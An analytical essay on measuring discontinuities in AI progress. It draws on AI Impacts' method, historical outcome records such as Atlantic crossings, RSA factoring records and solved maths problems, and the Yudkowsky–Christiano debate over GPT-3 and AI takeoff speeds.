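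A model's position on the loss trend doesn't show that few-shot ability had been improving gradually. Suppose the best models of 2018 and 2019 both score 2% on a few-shot test, and a 2020 model scores 50% with a loss that the trend would have reached in 2021. The new model is one year ahead on loss, but its discontinuity on the few-shot test is infinite, as it is after any flat record, because the earlier rate of progress was zero. Only the one-year figure shows how early the ability arrived, since the infinite one just reflects the lack of any sign of it in earlier scores.

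Falling short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold is not very informative here either, because compute was growing 4.5-fold a year. A model released in May 2020 would have needed about eight million times T5-11B's compute to be ten years ahead of that trend, and no developer could have paid for that much.

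## Using outcomes that people were already recording

A researcher may not need a stand-in for an ability, such as perplexity or training compute, if people have long recorded the result that a new technology produces. In 1900 there was no record of how fast aeroplanes crossed the Atlantic, but there was a long one for ships. If the metric is how fast a person can cross, a researcher can compare even the first aeroplane crossing with the past trend from ships.

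To compare new models with earlier systems, the metric must define the result without specifying the kind of system that produces it. For example, GPT-3 can be plotted on the same chart as earlier systems that learned from few labels by counting the labelled examples each needs to reach a fixed score. Records that people kept for practical reasons often go back much further, and using them doesn't require getting an old model running again.

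### The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* (2019) defines its record as the highest speed at which any real system could very probably have carried a person across the ocean alive. The record starts with Columbus and is densest between 1841 and 1909, when passenger liners competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest liner in regular service. Ships improved gradually; steamships needed more than ten days for the crossing in the late 1830s and about six by the 1870s, according to *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes*.

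In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland at 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest ocean liners. AI Impacts puts the flight 351 years ahead of the earlier trend.

Aeroplanes had not suddenly become four times faster. The Wright Flyer of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, or 26 knots, and ocean liners reached that speed in 1909. If the Wright Flyer could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships, below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. But the first aeroplanes flew a few hundred feet at a time, and a non-stop crossing was about 1,600 miles, so aeroplanes got faster for 16 years without affecting the record.

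A straight line between the two aircraft's speeds rises by 80 knots in those 16 years, or five knots a year. If every aeroplane on that line had been able to cross, the record's lead over the ships would have grown by a few knots each year, and the flight of 1919 would have been exactly on trend. Because an aeroplane needed enough range to cross before it could count, 16 years of gradual gains appeared in the record as a single jump.

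The jump was real for anyone who wanted to cross the ocean quickly, but it is poor evidence of how suddenly aeroplanes improved. It was also partly predictable, because someone who had followed the range and speed of aeroplanes could have estimated when one would first cross and how much faster than the ships it would be.

AI Impacts also suggests that neglected metrics jump more often. Progress came in smaller steps while shipping companies were competing for the Blue Riband than it did later, when fewer people were trying to break the record. In 1979, for example, an airliner with a 1965 design set a record for subsonic aircraft, so somebody could probably have set it years earlier. AI Impacts considers this only weak evidence.

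### Records in factoring large numbers

RSA is a widely used encryption method that relies on the difficulty of factoring, which here means finding two large prime numbers from their product. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of such products as a challenge, with cash prizes. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* explains that people still work through the list, although the contest ended long ago. The largest number factored so far makes a good outcome record because anyone can check a result by division, no matter who or what found it.

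*New RSA number factored* points out that some RSA numbers are named for their length in decimal digits and others for their length in bits (binary digits). RSA-260 has 260 decimal digits, or 862 bits, so it is larger than RSA-768, which has 768 bits.

The metric also has to exclude numbers with a special form that makes them easier to factor. LORIA's *Integer Factoring Records* lists one with 320 digits that was factored in 2012. RSA-896 has 270 digits, so it would not be a record if special numbers counted.

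People set the first records in this series without help from AI agents. UC San Diego's *New record set for cryptographic challenge* reports that one team factored both RSA-240 and RSA-250 using a free program called CADO-NFS. The program runs the number field sieve, the standard algorithm for numbers of this size.

On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260. Lu at first claimed, perhaps as a joke, to have used only pencil and paper, and Scientific American reported that AI had seemingly played no part. Lu's technical account came out six days later and described a large role for AI. kjfriedo summarises it in Slovak in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. Lu ran the number field sieve on graphics processors (GPUs), and Cognition's AI agents, called Devin, helped write and speed up the code, tune its settings and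 organise the computation. The factorisation took about 4,900 GPU-days and cost an estimated $414,000. Lu estimated that the most expensive step cost about a tenth of what it would have with the best publicly known methods.

Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored RSA-896. Weis (2026) gives the two factors in *RSA-896* and credits the work to himself "with Claude". *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs, and that the computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026) adds that Claude also managed the computation, which ran on up to 2,048 otherwise idle GPUs, and that the algorithm itself did not become meaningfully faster.

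In both cases, AI did engineering work on a known algorithm. Human programmers could presumably have done the same work, but nobody has measured how long it would have taken them. The record therefore shows the combined effect of AI agents, GPUs and money.

### Years of progress in factoring

Thome (2024), in *Large-scale computations for PKC*, gives the sizes and dates of the earlier records: 768 bits in December 2009, 795 in November 2019 and 829 in February 2020. For RSA-260, the calculation is:

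past rate = (829 − 768) ÷ 10.2 = 6.0 bits a year

years of progress = (862 − 829) ÷ 6.0 = 5.5

discontinuity = 5.5 − 6.6 = −1.1 years

RSA-260 was therefore about a year late. The same method gives the other results in the table, with each past rate measured from RSA-768 to the record just before the new one.

| Number | Date | Size (bits) | Years of progress | Discontinuity in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
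| RSA-250 | February 2020 | 829 | 12.5 | 12.2 |
| RSA-260 | 3 September 2026 | 862 | 5.5 | −1.1 |
| RSA-896 | 19 September 2026 | 896 | 6.1 | 6.0 |

RSA-896 was factored six years ahead of the trend, which is short of the ten-year threshold. Part of that lead made up for RSA-260 being factored late. Treating the two September 2026 results as a single advance on RSA-250 lowers the lead to 4.6 years.

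Bits may not be the best scale, since what matters to a codebreaker is the amount of work. The standard estimate for the number field sieve is

ln(work) ≈ 1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)

where N is the number to factor. By this formula, RSA-896 takes about 2.6 times as much work as RSA-260. (The reported computing times differ by a factor of 2.2, although the GPUs may not have been the same.) Using the logarithm of the work instead of the number of bits gives RSA-896 a lead of 5.7 years, so the choice of scale hardly matters here.

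The spacing of the challenge numbers matters more. From RSA-240 to RSA-270, each number is ten decimal digits, or about 33 bits, longer than the one before. At the past rate of 6.0 bits a year, one step takes five and a half years. If someone factors two of these numbers within a few weeks, the second will look more than five years early, whether or not AI was involved.

RSA-250 is an example from before AI agents. The same team had factored RSA-240 three months earlier, and the record had grown by 2.7 bits a year in the decade before that. RSA-250 therefore has a discontinuity of 12.2 years, which is twice that of RSA-896 and above the threshold. However, the discontinuity is hardly robust, because this series has only two earlier points.

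Long gaps between records don't necessarily mean that the technology stopped improving. Thome reports that RSA-240 took about 1,000 core-years (one core-year is one processor core running for a year), while the smaller RSA-768 took about 1,500. Computers and software had improved a lot in between, so a determined team could probably have set a new record before 2019. The same may be true of the gap from 2020 to 2026. Thome, who helped factor RSA-250, told Scientific American that RSA-260 should take roughly three times as much computation and was "certainly feasible".

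It is also somewhat uncertain which result deserves the six-year lead. *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks factoring records, lists RSA-270 as factored in 2026. RSA-270 has 895 bits, one fewer than RSA-896, so if it was factored first, almost all of the lead belongs to it. But Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, counts only two records in those 16 days, which suggests that RSA-270 came later and set no record.

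### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematicians also keep track of famous unsolved problems, and a solution counts whether it comes from a person or a program. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 were resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 through 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four.

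The metric here is the total number of problems resolved, and the past rate is the number per year. If fewer than 32 problems fell in those 34 years, the total was at most 31, which gives:

past rate = at most 31 ÷ 34 = 0.91 problems a year

years of progress = at least 32 ÷ 0.91 = 35.1

discontinuity = at least 35.1 − 0.5 = 34.6 years

This lead is well above the ten-year threshold. A lower total for the earlier period would make it even larger. For example, it would be about 54 years if 20 problems were resolved between 1992 and 2025. Chance can't explain a result of this size, since the old rate would usually produce zero or one solutions in six months.

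The past rate averages good and bad years. At the pace of the best year, which had four solutions, the 32 would equal eight years of progress and the lead would be 7.5 years. That is a useful lower figure, but the best of 34 years overstates the usual pace.

### Does the choice of problems explain the jump?

A ranking by mentions could favour problems that stayed open for a long time. A problem solved in 1995 had only a few years to collect mentions as an open problem, while one that stayed open until 2026 had decades. If the ranking counts mentions over the whole period, it will tend to leave out problems that people solved quickly, which will make the human rate look too low. Humanity's Last Exam has a similar bias against the models used to filter its questions.

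Only a very large bias could remove the jump. For the lead to fall below ten years, the true past rate would have to be above about three problems a year (32 ÷ 10.5), which is more than three times the highest rate compatible with djbinder's count. A fairer test would draw the list only from papers published before a certain date, then count how many of its problems people and AI systems solved afterwards.

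djbinder found no support for the idea that the AI results are mostly counterexamples. Those might be easy for AI because a computer can search through many candidates, and one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

The count also gives every problem equal weight. Papers may mention a problem often because it is important, it is easy to state or many other results depend on it, but none of these is the same as difficulty. So 35 years of progress on this list does not mean that mathematics as a whole advanced by 35 years.

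### One jump or several?

Several AI systems produced new mathematics in this period. Eisele mentions that in November a research version of Claude found a proof in complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. Faisal (2026), in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day*, describes a system that runs many copies of Google's Gemini 4 as a team, with people supplying only the initial prompts.

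Several systems contributed to the 35-year lead, so it can't be credited to any single release. Suppose four systems had each solved eight of the 32 problems, one after another. At 0.91 problems a year, eight problems equal 8.8 years of progress, so none of the four would have reached the ten-year threshold by itself. To tell whether a particular model was a jump, a researcher would need to know which problems it solved and which of those an earlier model could have solved.

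The number of systems that took part doesn't affect whether mathematics saw a jump. AI Impacts' survey includes a comparable case from ancient Egypt, where five pyramids built in about a century each set a new height record. The group regarded the first as a jump at the start of a period of faster growth. The mathematics count may be similar, but six months is too short to tell. At the same pace, the list of 100 would run out within about a year, and researchers would need a new one.

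The mathematics count also resembles the Atlantic record in including only complete successes. A partial solution is left out, just as a flight that ended in the middle of the ocean would have been. Rising scores on FrontierMath show that AI had been improving at mathematics for some time before the jump, but almost none of this progress could appear in a record of famous open problems until AI systems could solve one completely. The 35-year lead is therefore compatible with fairly steady improvement in the systems.

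### Abilities that outcome records miss

A record tracks one kind of result and can miss other important progress. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that AI agents working with cryptographers found a cheaper way to factor keys of that length and lowered the cost of forging signatures. This matters to anyone who still uses such keys, but it did not change the record for the largest number factored.

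Theoretical advances can also fail to show up in recorded outcomes. One of the Google papers that Faisal describes proves a limit on how long a new method takes to factor any whole number. This limit grows much more slowly with the number's size than the previous best proven limit, which dates from 1992. The number field sieve was already about that fast in practice, though nobody had proved it. The factoring record was still 896 bits on 1 December 2026, according to *Is RSA broken?*.

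A more basic limitation is that many abilities have no human record. People have always learned tasks from a few examples, but nobody kept yearly scores. Such scores would probably be close to flat anyway, because people don't get noticeably better at this from one year to the next. The first machine to beat people would then look almost infinitely far ahead of the trend. Outcome records work best where people were steadily improving with better tools, as shipbuilders and codebreakers were.

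A record of the best results also leaves out systems that are improving but not yet competitive. GPT-3 translated far better from examples in the prompt than GPT-2 had, but a record of the best available translations would not have shown this improvement unless GPT-3 beat every specialised system and every human translator. Researchers have to measure new systems separately to see such progress before it affects the record, as somebody could have measured the range of aeroplanes before 1919.

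## Does leaving out abilities without a trend hide real discontinuities?

Retests, stand-in trends and outcome records can replace some missing scores, but many abilities still have no usable record, and a count of discontinuities leaves them out. One can argue that this makes the count too low:

1. Important abilities often have no earlier scores.
2. The calculation leaves out abilities that have no earlier scores.
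3. Some of those abilities changed abruptly.
4. A count of discontinuities is therefore too low.

The count matters because people use it to judge how suddenly AI could change the world. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts uses the history of other technologies to estimate that the default chance of a large discontinuity is quite low. It then considers arguments that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks) is different, and finds them "uncompelling, but not decisively so". If the history omits the cases most like a new AI ability, the default estimate may be too low.

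Leaving out abilities without a trend can lower the count of discontinuities without lowering their rate. Suppose 40 abilities have a usable trend and ten of them jumped, which is 25%, while another 20 abilities have no trend. If five of those 20 jumped, the true count is 15 instead of ten, but the rate is still 25%. If ten of them jumped, the rate is 33%. A default chance is a rate, so anyone who argues that the omission makes it too low also has to show that abilities without a trend jump more often than the others.

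### Abilities missing from the record

Important abilities often lack earlier scores. Two AI safety researchers, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), touched on one reason while debating how suddenly AI will transform the world. Paul Christiano expects gradual change, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects much less warning. Christiano remarked that transformers, the network design behind the GPT models, had arrived before people started testing the tasks where they help a lot. Yudkowsky replied that a world-ending technology might start the same way, with no big jump on existing tests but much faster progress on tasks that were not yet popular.

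AI Impacts leaves out abilities without a prior trend rather than counting them as smooth, and it limits its claim that large jumps are rare to "natural and desirable metrics". Its estimated rate of large jumps could be too high or too low overall, because missing records may lower it while the group's choice of jump-prone trends raises it.

*A prior for technological discontinuities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tries to count jumps without requiring data. The writer took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, read about each one and judged whether its progress had been discontinuous. They counted 19 with a discontinuity, 13 with a possible one and 18 that probably had none. Twelve of the discontinuities seemed big.

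The writer guessed that AI Impacts would accept only about four of the 12 as large and robust, and argued that requiring robustness excludes real jumps that have poor data. For example, AI Impacts does not count the fall in book prices after the printing press reached Europe. A commenter from AI Impacts replied that the group had studied eight of the 50 technologies. Of those eight, the writer had judged seven to be plausible big jumps, and the group had found three to be large and robust. At that rate, about five of the 12 would pass.

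Requiring good data therefore removes seven or eight of the 12 big jumps. Some of those removed are probably real and some are probably mistakes, since the writer admits that someone interested in discontinuities may see too many. The post estimates that 8% to 24% of technologies had a big jump. Requiring good data hides two-thirds of the jumps if the true share is 24%, and none if it is 8%.

### Why neglected abilities might jump more often

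Christiano's argument for smooth progress also suggests where to expect jumps. He thinks technology improves gradually in the ways people are trying to improve it, while its other features change rapidly all the time. He uses this to explain why humans are so much better at technology than chimpanzees, since evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for it. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Once it sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight.

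Yudkowsky, who is on the other side of the debate, has a similar view of neglected areas. He argues that major technologies often start as odd prototypes in areas where few people are investing, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane did.

Abilities without earlier scores are often abilities that nobody was trying to improve. Before 2019, hardly anyone tested language models on learning from a prompt or trained them to do it. If Christiano and Yudkowsky are right about neglected areas, such abilities should jump more often than those with long records. AI Impacts' record of Atlantic crossings is weak evidence for this.

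This is a good reason to think the rate is too low for new abilities, though it doesn't show by how much. It applies mainly when an ability first appears. Once people find the ability valuable, they start to measure it and compete to improve it, and Christiano would then expect smoother progress.

### The dispute over GPT-3

GPT-3 became the main example in the comments on Yudkowsky and Christiano's debate. Matthew Barnett posted the chart of Penn Treebank scores in which GPT-3 is one or two years ahead of trend. He called this a discontinuity but "not a very shocking one", and suggested that people were impressed because OpenAI was good at marketing, a word he later took back. He argued that someone extending the trend line in 2018 could have predicted the date of a similar score to within a couple of years.

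Gwern replied that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity. In an imaginary interview, Gwern asks a forecaster at what perplexity a model could hack computers, how much money a further small improvement would be worth, and whether few-shot learning would appear at 0.1, 1, 10 or 100 billion parameters. The forecaster doesn't know, but can extend the perplexity trend. Gwern then challenged Barnett to name anyone who had predicted in 2018 both what GPT-2 would do at 1.5 billion parameters and that few-shot learning would follow in a model about ten times larger. Barnett knew of nobody, but answered that this was a far more specific question than whether models would reach GPT-3's measured level.

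Another commenter, Vaniver, thought that Barnett was drawing straight lines "in the wrong variables". Vaniver's example of a useful line was the Elo rating of Go programs, a number that predicts how often one player will beat another:

expected share of wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the program's rating minus its opponent's. Suppose a program gains 400 points a year and starts 800 points below the human champion.

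| Year | Rating relative to the champion | Expected share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −800 | 1% |
| 2 | −400 | 9% |
| 3 | 0 | 50% |

In year 3, the program is four years ahead of a linear trend in wins, but its rating is exactly on trend. Anyone who knew the champion's rating could have predicted the year the program would match it. For few-shot learning, the equivalent would have been the perplexity at which it becomes useful, which nobody knew.

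Barnett and Gwern can both be right, because GPT-3's perplexity was fairly predictable and its abilities were not. But an ability that nobody could predict may still have improved steadily. Gwern's questions show that forecasters could not say when few-shot learning would arrive, but they do not show that the models of 2019 lacked it. Nor does the surprise that people reported. Even nostalgebraist, who found the GPT-3 paper disappointing, accepted that worked examples and greater size had let language models do much better on standard benchmarks than people had expected, but people had no trend to base those expectations on.

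One commenter doubted that practical ability often diverges so sharply from perplexity. People rated the replies of Google's chatbot Meena for how sensible and specific they were, and these ratings rose almost linearly as perplexity fell. The commenter granted that arithmetic might be an exception.

Gwern also argued that a smooth line can hide breakthroughs. Each method improves along an S-shaped curve and then levels off, so the line continues only if somebody finds another method in time. Go programs had stalled in this way before AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players. A commenter called awenonian objected that if methods turned up in random order, a stronger method would sometimes come before a weaker one and cause a visible jump, so a long record without jumps would be evidence that progress is gradual. The objection is reasonable, but few-shot learning doesn't have a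 long record.

### Christiano's demand for a rival prediction

Yudkowsky sided with Gwern. He compared the case for gradual progress to a shell game, in which the abilities people notice jump around while somebody points to a smooth line underneath. Christiano thought this was unfair. He offered to predict benchmark scores, AI revenue or the number of jobs that AI does, and invited Yudkowsky to name another measure if these were wrong. Yudkowsky replied that the important milestones are hard to define in advance.

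Christiano and Yudkowsky also discussed Codex, OpenAI's programming model. Christiano expected its revenue to climb quickly to something under $10 million a year and then double every year, reaching at most $320 million after another five years. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap in two. His view allowed for almost anything, so no result could be strong evidence for or against it.

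Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one clear disagreement, about whether an AI system would win a gold medal by the end of 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano first put the chance below 4%, then raised it to 8% after looking at past contests. Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. The forecasting site Metaculus gave about 8% for a stricter version of the challenge. Christiano thought there was little to extrapolate from because few people had invested in automated theorem proving. This was therefore close to a forecast for an ability without a trend.

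In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by solving five of the six problems. Yudkowsky had given this outcome at least twice the probability that Christiano had. On this evidence alone, someone who had considered the two equally reliable should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one.

That is a modest shift. Christiano had worked out what a series of such bets would show if he gave each event 4% and Yudkowsky gave it 12%. If none of eight events happened, the odds would move towards Christiano by a factor of

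(0.96 ÷ 0.88)⁸ = 2.0

and if one did, they would move towards Yudkowsky by a factor of about 1.6. The Olympiad result is also poor evidence of an abrupt change. It came earlier than either man thought likely, but Google DeepMind's systems had already reached the silver-medal standard in 2024.

### Jumps from zero

Barnett objected that every product goes from zero revenue to some revenue, so such a jump doesn't distinguish AI from other products. He expected GPT-3's revenue to grow fairly smoothly after that. Vaniver agreed about the smooth growth but found the starting points more informative. For instance, we learn more about what horses have been worth to people from the invention of the stirrup and the car than from the long steady periods in between.

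The size of the first value matters more than the fact that it isn't zero. A product that earns $1 in its first year and one that earns $1 billion both started from zero, but only the second is remarkable. Christiano judges this without any earlier values by comparing what a project earns with what it cost. He would not be surprised if a technology that people spend $1 billion a year developing went from no profit to $1 billion a year, or if a project picked for its success returned ten times its cost. He would be very surprised if $1 billion of spending led to revenue of $100 billion a year.

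The comparison can separate an ordinary product launch from an extraordinary one, though it doesn't give a number of years. It works less well for abilities that are hard to sell. Yudkowsky also pointed out that competition can keep a company's earnings far below the value of what it makes.

Ignoring the size of the first value causes the opposite error: every new measure counts as an infinite jump. Suppose 20 abilities have a usable trend and five of them jumped, which is 25%. Researchers then publish 30 new benchmarks on which all older models score zero, and the next model scores a little above zero on each. Counting these as jumps raises the share to 35 out of 50, or 70%, although AI may not have improved any faster. The share would mostly reflect how many hard benchmarks, such as Humanity's Last Exam, people had written.

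### Jumps and smooth lines found in hindsight

Barnett accepted that people can find quite a few discontinuities by searching for them afterwards, but denied that they are large enough to make past trends useless for forecasting. Yudkowsky complained that somebody can likewise always draw a smooth line in hindsight, "once they know which graph to draw".

Astral Codex Ten illustrates Yudkowsky's point with an imaginary AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. A minor journal reports some progress on a benchmark in the year the AI goes from 5 to 15, and the AI transforms society in the year it goes from 66 to 200. Researchers who later discover the right metric will see the same rate of growth throughout, and AI Impacts' method would give a discontinuity of zero. That result would correctly describe the AI's IQ, but it would not have helped people who could see only the effects.

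A commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities* called the distinction between continuous and discontinuous change almost useless, arguing that anything can be made to look continuous with enough archives and variables. Even the coronavirus pandemic would qualify, because case numbers rose along a smooth curve. The commenter suggested asking instead whether a change was sudden for other large groups who had to respond to it. Progress in shipbuilding, for example, may have looked very different to the Aztecs. The post's writer replied that they had counted radar and powered flight as discontinuities despite intermediate versions, because progress in both had been unusually fast.

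Barnett also found it suspicious that the abilities that supposedly jump are hard to measure, while those that people can measure improve smoothly. Edouard Harris, another commenter, pointed to arithmetic, which is easy to measure but still jumped. He attributed the jump to developers increasing model size in large steps. If an ability follows an S-shaped curve as models grow, one step can carry it from near the bottom to halfway up. The gap between the two largest models in the GPT-3 paper is too wide to confirm this.

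The pattern that Barnett noticed is weak evidence for either side, because both would expect it. If measuring an ability leads people to work on it steadily, measured abilities will improve smoothly and real jumps will happen mostly where nobody is measuring. But jumps that are only vague impressions would also turn up where there are no scores to correct them.

Barnett and Harris also disagreed about the lack of predictions. Barnett argued that failing to foresee GPT-3's abilities counts only against people who tried to predict them. Harris answered that accurate forecasts of such abilities would be extremely valuable, so if nobody tried, the task was probably too hard. He allowed a partial exception for OpenAI, which had bet correctly that larger models would become more capable in general.

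### Which dimensions should count

Commenters on *A prior for technological discontinuities* also disagreed about what to measure when looking for a jump. One called GPT-3 an almost central example of continuous progress because its perplexity followed a known law. Another replied that this depends on how far GPT-3 improved on the best earlier perplexity, not on whether researchers had expected it to. Someone in the discussion proposed counting a jump in any "strategically significant" dimension, such as reasoning, common sense or writing code, rather than in one chosen dimension, but thought GPT-3 was probably not a discontinuity in any of them.

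The rule makes discontinuities much easier to find. If k independent dimensions each have a probability q of jumping, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − q)^k

If q is 8%, the lower estimate for technologies in general, the chance that at least one dimension jumps is 34% for five dimensions and 57% for ten. The true figures would be lower if the dimensions tend to jump together, and higher if people can add dimensions after seeing the results. To prevent such additions, the list has to be fixed in advance.

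Whether to use this rule depends on what one wants to know. Someone worried about a dangerous ability arriving without warning should care about a jump in any dimension that could be dangerous. The commenter from AI Impacts, for example, found a jump in predicting geopolitics more concerning than one in diagnosing cancer. The share of dimensions that jump is a better figure for judging how smoothly AI improves in general, and in this example it stays at about 8% however long the list is.

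The commenters also disagreed about money. One argued that if a developer gets better results by spending more on a method with predictable returns, any jump is in the spending and not in the technology. Another pointed out that several of AI Impacts' discontinuities had come from spending. To see how large such a jump could be, one commenter imagined a secret government project costing $1 trillion, compared with about $100 million for the AI projects of the time. That is 10,000 times as much, and at the 3.4-month doubling time from OpenAI's *AI and compute*, it equals

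log₂(10,000) × 3.4 months = 45 months

or just under four years of progress. A count that uses AI Impacts' ten-year threshold would miss even this jump, so it can be too low for AI even when the record is complete.

### Four tests for a hidden discontinuity

To show that a count has missed a real discontinuity, one needs more than an empty record and a surprising result. Four tests would rule out the main alternative explanations:

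- **Somebody defined the ability before the result.** Otherwise a researcher can choose the definition to fit the jump.
- **Researchers have retested older systems with good elicitation.** Otherwise the older systems may have had the ability without anyone noticing.
- **The score is fine-grained.** Otherwise the test may have recorded steady gains as zeros.
- **The gap survives every reasonable stand-in trend.** Otherwise the ability may have arrived about when other measures would suggest.

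GPT-3's few-shot learning, meaning good results on many kinds of task with no change to the weights, meets some of these tests but not others:

| Test | Evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Defined beforehand | OpenAI had tested GPT-2 without changing its weights in 2019, using worked examples for translation and questions | Broadly |
| Older systems retested | XLNet did badly on two tasks, and METR tested GPT-2 on 66 short ones | No |
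| Fine-grained score | Many benchmark scores are well above the floor, but arithmetic answers had to be exactly right | Partly |
| Survives stand-in trends | GPT-3's lead is one to two years by perplexity and zero to 1.3 years by training compute | No |

The definition is only broadly settled because GPT-2's tests covered so few tasks. Brown and colleagues chose their much wider range of tasks themselves and invented some of them.

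The lack of retests is the easiest problem to fix. A researcher could run T5-11B and other surviving models from 2019 on GPT-3's benchmarks, including worked examples in the prompt and putting as much effort into choosing prompts as Brown and colleagues did. Good scores would show that the ability was older than GPT-3. Poor scores would be weaker evidence, as the later success with DeBERTa shows, but they would make a real jump more likely.

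Gwern would presumably reject the stand-in trend test because it relies on the perplexity line, which Gwern considers uninformative. The objection is partly right, since a stand-in trend shows only how early an ability appeared. Failing the test is therefore evidence against the claim that GPT-3's few-shot learning was many years ahead of its time, but not against the claim that the ability changed abruptly, which depends on the retests and the fine-grained scores.

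GPT-3's few-shot learning may be a hidden discontinuity, but nobody has shown that it is, so for now it should stay under "not assessable" in a count of discontinuities.

Even the wave of mathematics problems solved in 2026 would not pass all of these tests. The record counts only complete solutions, so finding out how close older models could come would require giving them the same problems and the same computing budget.
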